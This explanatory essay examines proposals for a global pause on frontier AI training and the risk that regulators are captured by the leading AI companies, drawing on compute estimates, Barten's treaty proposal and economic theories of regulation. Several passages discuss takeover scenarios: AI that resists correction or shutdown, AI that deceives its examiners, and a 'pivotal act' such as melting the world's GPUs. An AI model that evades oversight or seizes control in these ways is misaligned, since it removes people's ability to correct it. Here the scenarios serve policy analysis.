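# Extending AI regulation to every developer: the case for a global pause and the problem of regulatory capture

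## What a global pause and regulatory capture are

A global pause on AI development is a proposed rule that would stop every developer in every participating country from training AI systems above a stated limit, either for a set period or until certain conditions are met. Regulatory capture occurs when rules, or the officials who apply them, come to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. A pause is vulnerable to capture because it needs an authority that can order some of the world's richest companies to stop. Those companies have a strong reason to influence that authority, both when it writes the rule and when it decides whether to lift it.

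Pause proposals aim at frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the companies that train them.

### How developers make a frontier model

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts step by step until the model predicts text well. Engineers call this a training run, and for a frontier model it requires thousands of specialised chips working together in a data centre for weeks or months. The run starts with pretraining on a vast body of text, followed by post-training, in which the developer teaches the model skills such as reasoning, coding and following instructions.

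Post-training probably now uses more computing than pretraining, although pretraining has a reputation as the slowest and most expensive stage and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) still presents it that way. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while post-training's share rose from about 5% to 55%. If that is even roughly right, a rule that counted only pretraining would miss most of the training.

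The size of a run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The research institute Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of March 2023, and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, though it marks the Grok figure as speculative. Some arithmetic gives a feel for the scale. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip will do 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A single one running flat out would need about 665 years to train GPT-4, and ten thousand of them would need 24 days. (Real clusters never run flat out, so the true figure would be higher.)

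That many chips need a building, a power supply and a seller, which is why most pause proposals set their limit in compute. The building also takes months to construct. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one is twelve months.

Compute is only a proxy for capability, though. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a fifth of GPT-4's total. Yet it scores 139 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, while the original GPT-4 scores 126. Better data and better methods made up the difference, and the gains from methods are called algorithmic progress. For this reason, Finke expects AI to keep improving under a fixed compute limit, even one lower than what developers commonly use.

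### Who can make one, and how far the others trail

Very few companies can build frontier models. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmark tests, with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, scored 47, and Tom's Hardware placed OpenAI, Google and Meta between the two. Gul (2026) counts three leading American companies and a changing group of dozens in China in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Besides Moonshot, the most important Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) describes how all three have released models that challenged American ones.

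Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights, usually without the training data or code, and anyone may download them. No regulator can recall the copies, but the largest models take a lot of hardware to run. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more accelerator chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

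How far the followers trail is disputed, with recent estimates ranging from two to ten months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In a separate comparison of open-weight and closed models from any country, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind.

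How far Chinese models appear to lag depends heavily on the tests. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found them four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions outsiders have not seen. He suspects that Chinese labs "teach to the test", perhaps unintentionally, as Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports. The newest estimates vary just as much. Tom's Hardware wrote in November that the gap might be growing to nine months. A week later, the engineer Sebastian Raschka found most open-weight models two to six months behind at release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro level with a Claude model only 64 days older, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. He uses a fixed early version of the Artificial Analysis index so that he can compare models across years. Part of the disagreement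 arises because Artificial Analysis had just added tests to its index that Chinese models do badly on.

Headlines are a poor guide to the AI gap between China and the US. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared in July, when Kimi K3 ranked third in the world, but by mid-September it ranked ninth. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* concerns a score on a single benchmark, and a three per cent difference in score is weak evidence of how many months of work it represents.

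Private and government tests deserve more weight than public ones, because developers can't train for questions they haven't seen. On that basis, six to nine months is a fair estimate of how far Chinese developers trail American ones at the end of 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a similar range in an essay quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He writes that the American lead is usually at most six to twelve months, and that the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. These comparisons mostly cover released models, so they miss models that companies have trained but not released.

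The lag could also change if the leaders stopped. Qian thinks the main limit on Chinese developers is the supply of advanced chips and memory, which a halt in America would not increase. US agencies also accuse Chinese firms of distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, though several of the leading Chinese labs deny relying on it. If the accusation is true, Chinese developers owe some of their speed to American models, and a pause in America would slow them too.

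### Restricting some developers or all of them

Suppose a government sets a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. If approved companies may exceed it and everyone else may not, the rule is a selective restriction, usually imposed through licences that developers must hold before they train or release a covered system. If nobody may exceed it, including the leading companies, the rule is a universal restriction. A pause is a universal restriction that its makers intend to lift on a set date or when a condition is met. In *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023), Otto Barten, who works on reducing existential risk, argued that a regime strong enough to enforce a selective restriction could also deny advanced AI to the approved companies.

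Pacing is milder than a pause. It slows frontier development through waiting periods, tests or limits, without stopping it. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks counts as pacing, although news reports called it a pause. The decision bound no other company, and Amodei considers a general halt unfeasible and undesirable, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026).

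The taxi trade offers an example of regulatory capture. To protect passengers, a city requires a permit for every cab and limits the number of permits. The limit makes each permit valuable, so permit holders turn up at every hearing to oppose new ones on safety grounds. Passengers lose only a little on each ride and don't attend. After some years the rule protects permit holders more than passengers, even if nobody has taken a bribe. Critics see the same danger in AI. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that rules aimed only at labs with large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and keep out newcomers, as Freedom Bunker reports.

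### The open letter of 2023 and the debate that followed

The demand for a pause reached the general public on 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all AI labs for an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Work on existing systems could continue.

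When Fortune (2023) covered the letter a week later, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The number of signatures later passed 31,000. Fortune pointed out that the letter gave no method of verification.

Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* reports that governments took more interest in AI after the letter, while companies went on accelerating. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released a little over two years after GPT-4, took about 24 times as much compute. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, which has drawn over 134,000 signatures. Where the letter sought a pause of fixed length, the statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably.

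People who already worried about AI argued over what a pause would involve. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate on its online forum in 2023, and the blogger Scott Alexander sorted the positions in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*.

His "simple pause" is the one in the open letter: everyone stops for six months, starting now. Nobody in the debate defended it, although many participants had signed the letter. Most expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Another problem was compute overhang. Chips keep improving during a pause, so when it ends, developers can jump ahead in one step instead of moving gradually with time to find faults. And if only the careful companies obey, they give up their lead for nothing.

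A "surgical pause" comes later. The leading labs wait until they are close to building something dangerous, because safety researchers learn more from advanced models, and then stop for slightly less time than their lead. In Alexander's example, a West that is two years ahead of China stops for just under two years. A single leading lab could do this alone. Alexander admits that nobody may know when danger is near or how long the lead is. The estimates for 2026 support his concern, because the uncertainty about the lead is almost as large as the lead itself. A lead of six to nine months would also permit a pause of a few months at most.

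A "regulatory pause" lasts until a competent regulator exists. David Manheim, one of the debaters, proposed an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would approve small systems with little scrutiny and examine frontier models for dangerous abilities. Alexander expects such an agency to refuse too often, as he thinks regulators of drugs, nuclear power and housing have done, but he thinks this is tolerable if the alternative is catastrophe. People who fear that an AI could deceive its examiners, or do harm from inside the test environment, consider even this too weak and want a total stop. Alexander doubts that a total stop could last more than a few decades, since better chips and algorithms would eventually make frontier training possible on ordinary computers.

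Supporters of a pause fear that developers will build AI systems that pursue their own goals and that nobody can correct or shut down, which at worst could cause human extinction. They also think safety research and public institutions won't catch up unless frontier development stops for a while.

Some opponents reject this premise. Nora Belrose argued in the debate that efforts to make language models behave well have succeeded so far, and that safety researchers need advanced models to work with. Quintin Pope saw the concentration of power as the main danger, and he expected regulation built around a few supposedly safer companies to make it worse.

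Manheim came away convinced that most of the disagreement was about predictions and very little of it about values, which would mean that evidence can settle some of it. Anyone who designs a pause, or has to judge one, needs answers to these questions:

1. Does the power to stop some developers carry over to stopping all of them?
2. Who gains from a licence, from a ceiling (a fixed limit below which followers may still catch up) and from a freeze (a halt that holds each developer at its present level)?
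3. How far would the leading companies' own proposals of 2026 bind those companies?
4. What does the rule forbid, and from what size of training run?
5. How could inspectors find a forbidden run, and who could stop it?
6. Why would rival states accept the same limit?
7. What harm can the pause itself do?
8. Who decides that it is over, and on what evidence?

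## Checking the step from restricting some developers to restricting all

Otto Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit based in the Netherlands that informs the public about threats to human survival. He wrote *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* because he thought researchers and companies were concentrating too much on alignment, which means getting an AI system to act on human values or on the intentions of the people in charge of it. In his view, aligning one system isn't enough. What matters is whether anybody, ever, builds a powerful system that is not aligned. His argument has five steps:

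1. A safe AI does not stop anyone else from building an unsafe one.
2. So even if researchers solve alignment, the world still needs rules that keep unsafe developers away from the most powerful AI.
3. Governments that have such rules can apply them to the leading labs as well.
4. If they do, the result is a pause.
5. If they can keep the pause up, nobody builds an AI that takes over the world, and the danger is gone even though nobody has solved alignment.

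Barten concludes that people who want to prevent human extinction should put regulation ahead of alignment. He is writing only about AI takeover, and he sees no reason to stop a company that can prove its system is safe and beneficial.

The first step is hard to dispute on its own, because making a chatbot in California harmless doesn't make a dangerous one elsewhere any safer. One reader thought the unsafe AI might be slow to arrive, giving regulators time to prepare. Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, is more pessimistic. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* he argues that aligned AI will spread to many owners unless the first group to control it stops the others, and that whoever then attacks first will probably win.

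Before regulation became the favoured answer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, wanted the first aligned AI to carry out a pivotal act, a single intervention that stops anyone from building an unsafe AI afterwards. His usual example is melting all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. Readers who knew his work explained that the act should be as small as possible, so that a narrow system with limited alignment could carry it out. Melting the GPUs would still be illegal, and other countries might treat it as an act of war. By 2023, Barten saw no leading lab or government planning such an act. They were discussing regulation to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands.

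Herd doubts that the idea has been abandoned. He thinks the first group to control such an AI will probably attempt a pivotal act before others catch up, even if it's risky. If he is right, restricting only some developers is more dangerous than it looks, because it protects the lead that a few approved companies would need for the attempt.

The third step depends on what Barten means by regulation. He defines it as any solution with the capacity to limit "any actor's access to advanced AI for any period of time". If "any actor" means every actor, a regulator with that capacity could stop the leading labs, but someone still has to show that the licensing schemes under discussion would create such a regulator. If it means at least one actor, those schemes qualify easily, but it no longer follows that they could stop Google. The definition therefore can't settle whether the step holds, which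 depends on what the regulator would actually do.

### How much of the machinery carries over

Barten answers that the regulation needed in the two cases is "almost exactly the same". He points out that the labs already propose rules to keep almost everyone but themselves from building such AI.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for such rules. Most of the tools in these proposals apply to chips and data centres. Chip makers would report whom they sell to. Cloud providers, which rent out computing, would report how much each customer uses and turn away customers without a licence. Inspectors would visit routinely, or at short notice if they suspected a violation. The table below assumes a limit on training compute and compares a regulator that exempts approved companies with one that exempts nobody.

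| Function | With approved companies exempt | With nobody exempt | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register chips | Makers and sellers report transfers, and a registry records who holds the chips | The same reports and the same registry | Yes |
| License training | An office decides who may exceed the limit | Nobody may exceed it, so the office deals only with smaller runs and with requests to lift the limit | Mostly falls away |
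| Inspect | Inspectors look for secret runs by outsiders and check that licence holders keep their terms | Inspectors use the same methods, mainly at the leading companies' own sites | The methods do |
| Block | Cloud providers refuse unlicensed customers | Someone must also stop companies that own their data centres | In part |
| Punish | Fines, and loss of the licence | No licence is left to withdraw, and the penalty must outweigh the gain from being the only one to go ahead | Only if the penalties are heavier |

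Counting chips and operations works the same way whoever owns the data centre, and it includes some of the hardest technical work. Scholefield and colleagues rank checks built into the hardware as the least feasible of four kinds of verification, because they need more research and may require governments to replace or refit chips already in use. Hardware checks developed for a licensing scheme would also work for a pause.

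Blocking is different. Google trains frontier models in its own data centres, so Google the cloud provider would have to refuse Google the developer.

A universal restriction may also need powers that a selective one would not. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that the pause that would reduce risk most includes a moratorium on making some kinds of computing hardware, which would limit the compute overhang. No government would order that while its approved companies were still buying chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes a ban on research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Under a selective restriction, approved labs would continue to do research that advances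 towards superintelligence.

In other respects, a universal restriction is simpler. A selective regulator has to judge which companies and models are safe, and the tests for this are poor. The UK's AI Security Institute has stated that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A regulator that forbids every training run above a compute limit only has to measure how much compute each run uses. Under a selective restriction, the approved companies would also keep finding methods that need less compute, and thieves could steal their weights, so the regulator would have to watch ever smaller developers. A universal restriction slows both the discovery of these methods and the theft of weights, though research on small models would continue.

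The bigger differences are political. As long as the leading companies are exempt, they have a reason to support the regulator, because it keeps their competitors out. Without the exemption, they have a reason to fight it, and they have more money and engineers than it does. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* favors an international ban on superintelligence until developers can prove it safe, but concedes that such a ban needs a lot of political buy-in and that light rules may be easier to pass. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet.

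The regulator would also lose technical help. Developers know their own models best, and they control the access that testers need to examine a model's inner workings. A company that expects a licence in return has a reason to help, but no licences are on offer during a pause. Losing this help hardly matters while the rule is a plain compute limit, but the help becomes very important once someone has to decide whether a new model is safe enough to lift the limit.

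Removing the exemption does, however, help persuade rival states. China has little reason to sign a treaty that lets American companies keep building while Chinese ones stop. PauseAI, which campaigns for a global pause, doesn't expect any country or company to risk its competitive advantage for long unless the others stop too.

A selective restriction lets the developers best able to train a frontier model do so, which leaves weaker developers as the potential cheats. If the restriction covers everyone, the strongest developers become the main ones to monitor, because each knows that a secret training run could put it ahead of rivals who have stopped. The London Futurists podcast episode *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025) covers both the strong temptation to break the rules for commercial or military advantage and the possibility that cheating will be hard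 to detect. However, a small number of companies with known data centres are at least easier to monitor than an unknown number of small ones.

So Barten is right that the tools for counting and tracing compute would be "almost exactly the same", but too optimistic about the power needed to use them. Suppose the United States sets a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and exempts its three leading companies. Few other American developers could afford to exceed it, so the regulator might go for years without having to stop a large run, and nobody would know whether it could stop OpenAI.

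### Objections from Barten's readers

One reader of Barten's post argued that safe AI could defend against unsafe AI that came later. If an AI were aligned well enough to do AI research and run factories and security forces, its owners could use it to build an enormous industrial lead, partly in space. Any unsafe AI that came later would then face a civilisation with vastly greater resources. That civilisation could block bioweapons with barriers, detectors and sterilisation, find software flaws before attackers did, and send a swarm of interceptors against each nuclear missile. On this view, the world needs a lasting ban only if alignment fails.

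Barten replied that an AI aligned to humans has to wait for human permission. He expects most people to be frightened by an alien industry that is growing more powerful than they are, and to rein it in, whatever the companies promise. He also thought it uncertain that an AI just strong enough to take over the world would be strong enough to build industry in space. The reader answered that governments might not have time to wait for the public. Growth that fast could allow one country to disarm its rivals, so governments would have to choose between racing and agreeing to hold back, under a deal they could verify or would have to trust. A deal between rivals to hold back is a universal restriction, so the reader's position is closer to Barten's than either of them remarked.

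Barten returned to the question two years later in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025), which argues that a defensive AI would have to obey the law because its owners are liable for what it does. If it worked as a private security company, it could do little outside its clients' servers. If it worked as a police force, it could act only after someone had broken a law, and only on its own country's territory. An attacking AI could ignore these limits, and it might need only one successful line of attack to take over, in which case strong defences elsewhere wouldn't help.

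The legal point is weaker than it looks, because defenders have lawful access to money, staff and official cooperation, and a government that believed in the threat could relax the rules for them, which Barten and Martin acknowledge. They conclude that the balance between attack and defence is uncertain, whereas in 2023 Barten had bet that attack would win. Herd, in a comment on their work, expected such defences to help against AI at roughly human level but not against AI that plans and invents far better than people, so they would be a stopgap for months to years. These arguments are about contests between systems that don't exist, so a prediction that either side would win deserves little weight.

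Barten and Martin make one observation that holds whichever side wins. Whether or not a government owns an aligned AI, it can block a dangerous project before anyone deploys it if it has political support, and it has no lawful way to do so otherwise.

Another reader was more afraid of the enforcers, and argued that a regime able to guarantee permanently that nobody builds an unauthorised AI would have to be more stable than any state in history. It could also lock in a society that most liberal democracies would dislike. Barten answered that people would keep their democracies and their freedom of expression, and that some industries and researchers would lose the right to do some things, as often happens. He added that the labs' plans for restricting everyone else require almost the same regulation. The reader still worried that leaders could turn the regime's surveillance against dissidents,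 and asked for an enforcement mechanism that could stop unaligned AI but could not be used that way.

The point about the labs' plans is an effective reply to supporters of strict licences, who have already accepted the enforcement machinery, but not to someone who rejects both licences and pauses. It also doesn't provide the safeguard that the reader went on to ask for. The extent of the danger depends mainly on how much computing power a dangerous AI needs. Monitoring large data centres intrudes on few people, but if developers could train such an AI across many home computers, the authorities would have to control home computers. Another reader thought the measures for this looked quite authoritarian.

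Another commenter called the choice between regulation and a pivotal act a false one. The commenter expected regulation to buy time for new AI-based technologies to gradually reduce the risks and strengthen the regulators, until the world was secure. The plan works only if AI improves slowly enough for the defences to keep up.

Barten comes closest to an answer in the post itself, where he allows for combining approaches. For example, a state could enforce hardware rules with the help of aligned AI, and some rules might improve the odds for defenders. He calls for research into more such combinations. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Barten had also published *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, Riley Harris objected that even one aligned AI could help detect and prevent dangerous ones. Barten agreed that a state could use it this way and that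 this might reduce the risk somewhat, but he found it far-fetched compared with getting any regulation passed at all.

After this concession, he can no longer maintain his boldest claim, that aligning an AI would not reduce existential risk. If aligned AI can help enforce a restriction, alignment research is part of the plan, and he can conclude only that regulation should come first.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

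In November 2024 Barten published a milder proposal in TIME. He acknowledged that many people find an immediate global pause politically unpalatable, and asked whether the world has to stop now, when AI can still do a lot of good. Under his Conditional AI Safety Treaty, countries including at least the United States and China would agree in advance to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Public AI safety institutes, which governments have set up to test models, would decide when AI had reached that point. Existing systems and narrow tools for tasks such as climate modelling could continue as before.

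Scholefield and colleagues set out the terms four months later. The institutes choose a compute threshold and revise it as methods improve. Above the threshold, public testers with access to each model's inner workings examine it at intervals during its development. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the member states must make sure development pauses. Accredited private auditors can check each developer's security and management, and cloud providers report how much compute their customers use. Ideally the treaty would cover military models as well as civilian ones.

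Nobody would be exempt, not even an international research laboratory, which several other plans do exempt. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere except at one international institution called MAGIC. His limit would apply from the start, whereas Barten's halt would bind every developer but take effect only after the institutes raise the alarm.

Miotti also wants regulators to hold regular drills to measure how long it takes to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. Barten's treaty could include such drills for the leading companies, so that regulators would learn before a crisis whether those companies obey.

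The treaty's strictness depends on who bears the burden of proof. In the article, Barten would let labs build more general AI if they could show that the yearly risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002%, or one in 50,000. He describes this as the risk that society accepts from nuclear reactors, while the later paper cites the US nuclear regulator's goal for damage to a reactor core, which is one in 10,000. The difference doesn't matter in practice for AI, because nobody can measure the risk of losing control that precisely. If developers must prove safety, the treaty therefore amounts to a pause above the threshold from its first day, whereas if the institutes must prove danger, training continues until they find something alarming.

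Scholefield and colleagues use both standards. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, but the pause follows when they determine that it is unacceptable. This leaves open what happens when the institutes can't tell, which will often be the case with present tests. Anyone drafting an actual treaty should settle this first, because a company that wants to keep training will argue that doubt counts in its favour.

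When the article appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a reader asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to be able to stop there. Miotti makes a similar complaint about companies' voluntary safety policies, under which development continues until auditors have clear evidence of danger. Christiano defends such conditions. He thinks a pause is much more feasible once there are good safety standards and significant evidence of danger, but he doesn't know whether it would be feasible even then.

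Barten trusts the institutes because they are public bodies, independent of the mostly private labs. But an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country. An American institute would then judge American companies and a Chinese one Chinese companies, each aware of what its country stood to lose. The article lists China among the countries with such an institute, but according to the later paper, China has no official one, although five Chinese organisations together do similar work.

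The treaty leaves the third step of Barten's argument intact, because its limits apply to the leading labs, but it changes the fifth step. In 2023 he could claim that a lasting pause removes the danger without anyone solving alignment. Under the treaty, developers may continue whenever they satisfy the institutes, so safety depends on the institutes having a reliable way to tell a safe system from a dangerous one. Finding one is a large part of the alignment problem.

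### Which steps are logical and which need evidence

The fourth step is a definition. The fifth is nearly one, since an AI that nobody can build will not take over the world, but it depends on governments being able to sustain the pause, and that needs evidence. One commenter on Christiano's essay expected a strong international treaty to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%, partly because treaties are hard to enforce and partly because alignment may be too difficult to solve in the time gained.

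The first step can be judged by logic alone if the safe AI merely exists. If its owners use it to defend themselves or to stop others, its effect on unsafe developers is an empirical question, and whether the second step's lasting rules are needed depends on the answer.

The third step, that a regulator able to stop everyone can stop the leading labs, is trivially true. Whether a particular regulator can do so depends on its legal powers, its budget and the strength of its opponents. Supporters of strict licences can't dismiss a pause as technically unenforceable, because their own scheme needs most of the same registries and inspectors. They can still argue that a pause would cost too much, or that the leading companies would defeat it. The second argument gets stronger each year the companies hold valuable licences, so a legislator who wants to keep the option of a pause should write the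 power to stop the leading companies into the first law.

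## Finding out who gains from a licence, a ceiling and a freeze

A regulator that can stop the leading AI companies would be valuable to anyone who could influence its decisions, so those companies might prefer helping to write its rules to fighting them. Economists have asked since the 1970s why firms sometimes want rules that bind them, and their answers apply to a pause as well as to a licence.

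### Why firms ask for regulation

The best-known account of who gains from regulation comes from George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. His 1971 paper, *The theory of economic regulation*, argues that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. The state can forbid things, which no company can do, and an industry can use that power to keep out new rivals, hamper substitutes (as butter producers would like to do to margarine) or hold up prices.

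An industry could also ask for cash, but new firms would then enter to claim a share. American oil refiners instead obtained limits on imported oil, which cost the public about $5 billion a year. By Stigler's figures, the refiners would have been just as satisfied with half that amount in cash if they hadn't had to share it with new firms.

His clearest cases are about keeping new firms out of a market. The board that regulated American airlines had not let any new major carrier start since 1938. Interstate trucking companies needed a federal licence, and their number fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew enormously.

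A rule can serve the public and a private interest at once. Heavy trucks damage roads, and in the early 1930s every state limited their weight. But Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, and so could not compete with the railway, and only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. Stigler compared the 48 states and found looser limits where roads were better, where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances, so that trucks threatened them less.

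Stigler's general claim goes further than his evidence. When he tested whether large and urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he called the results "not robust". A critical essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five weaknesses in his article. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

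The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, in which rules that do some good can still weaken competition (summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Large drug companies can afford the trials that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires much more easily than small innovators can, and the bank safety rules of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business. This matters for AI because David Manheim used the FDA as his model for a regulator of frontier systems.

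Firms can gain even from a rule that costs them money. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, consider a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. A new rule makes production dearer for all of them. The small firms produce less, the price rises, and the dominant firm earns more on each sale. It profits whenever

its own rise in average cost < k × the rivals' rise in marginal cost, with k = 1 / (1 + e / (s(1 − m))).

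Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. Here e measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, s measures how strongly small firms expand when it rises, and m is the dominant firm's market share. If e = 1, s = 2 and m = 60%, then k is 0.44, so a rule that adds a dollar to the rivals' marginal cost benefits the dominant firm if it adds less than 44 cents to its own. If m is 90%, the limit drops to 17 cents, because rivals that supply only a tenth of the market have little influence on the price. A firm that already dominates therefore gains less from burdening its rivals than one that still has serious competition.

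Self-interest alone rarely gets a law passed. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, gives the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned openly for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them too, because the laws shut their competitors for a day. Regulators were content because a law that closes every bar is easy to administer. Yandle expects such coalitions to succeed most often when the public has a real concern and the proposed solution also moves money to an organised group.

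### The licensing proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI development above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety standards. He also asked senators not to burden small companies, researchers and open-source projects working below that scale.

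Critics quickly saw the proposal as an example of Stigler's theory. The following month, the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm funds AI startups, used Yandle's term "bootleggers" for company chiefs who wanted the government to shield them from startups and open models. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Clément Delangue, head of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, also warned of capture. Developers of open-weight models had a particular reason to object because they could not meet any licence condition that required them to recall a released model.

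These critics had interests of their own. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, lists statements by all three among accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser. The list also includes Altman's hearing. The essay *Reverse regulatory capture* describes complaining of capture as a tactic an industry uses to avoid regulation. Since both sides stood to gain, their motives don't show who was right about the licence.

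After his Senate testimony that month, Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if its rules were too hard to meet, according to a Reuters report cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). A company that wanted any strict rule as a barrier to competitors would have welcomed the European one. Altman may have wanted a licence whose terms OpenAI could influence, or he may have thought the American idea was good and the European draft was bad.

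Stigler's own work gives two reasons to doubt that an AI licence would protect its holders as well as a taxi permit does. He found that states with many livestock farmers licensed veterinarians later, because the farmers were organised customers who would have had to pay more. AI companies sell to banks, software firms and manufacturers, which can also organise. He also argued that nobody can regulate just one part of an integrated market for long, because the excluded suppliers press to get in. An American licence would therefore do little for its holders unless the government also kept out Chinese open-weight models.

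### What studies of company influence have found

Wei and colleagues define capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Bad policy made without industry influence doesn't qualify, nor does successful lobbying for a good rule. The definition covers rules that are too weak as well as rules that keep out competitors.

In January and February 2024, researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly Americans from government, universities and civil society. They contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The experts mainly feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, and in two of them the expert doubted that this applied to AI. One thought AI developers had not yet earned enough to defend a market position.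 The other, an economist, said that such barriers do not matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

The first reason is out of date because the leading companies now earn substantial revenue and are preparing to sell shares to the public. The economist's reason still holds at the frontier, since a company that can pay a billion dollars for a training run can also pay for lawyers and auditors. An agency could refuse it a licence anyway.

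The experts most often named agenda-setting as the way companies exert influence, mentioning it in 15 of the 17 interviews. For example, companies tell officials that regulation would hand victory to China, or publish voluntary safety policies that legislators then use as a template. Direct lobbying came up in 13 interviews, industry's hold on academic research in 10 and control over information in 9. Several experts said companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act, for example by raising its compute threshold so that fewer models counted as advanced. Companies could weaken a pause the same way, by getting its limit set above anything they plan to train.

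The study counts what experts mentioned and does not measure how much any channel changed a law. The interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would often disagree about which outcomes go against the public interest. Most of them did not think American AI policy was captured at the time.

Newer work using other material also finds that companies resist rules more often than they ask for them. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane and six co-authors (2026), examines news coverage of large international AI events. It identifies 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, which compares the methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles can show that a tactic exists, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, because journalists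 report what stands out. Abiri argues that talk of an arms race with China persists partly because companies prefer freedom from oversight. His main example is a proposal in Congress in 2025 to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that officials who recognise their own ignorance turn to companies for help because the technology changes fast and a few firms hold most of the money and knowledge.

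Together, these studies suggest that a weak rule is more likely than one that shields incumbents from competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because of the risk of capture, yet it notes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules rather than seeking new barriers. It also names other groups with a stake in controlling AI because it may threaten their income, including lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry. An agency influenced by these groups might restrict AI far more than safety requires.

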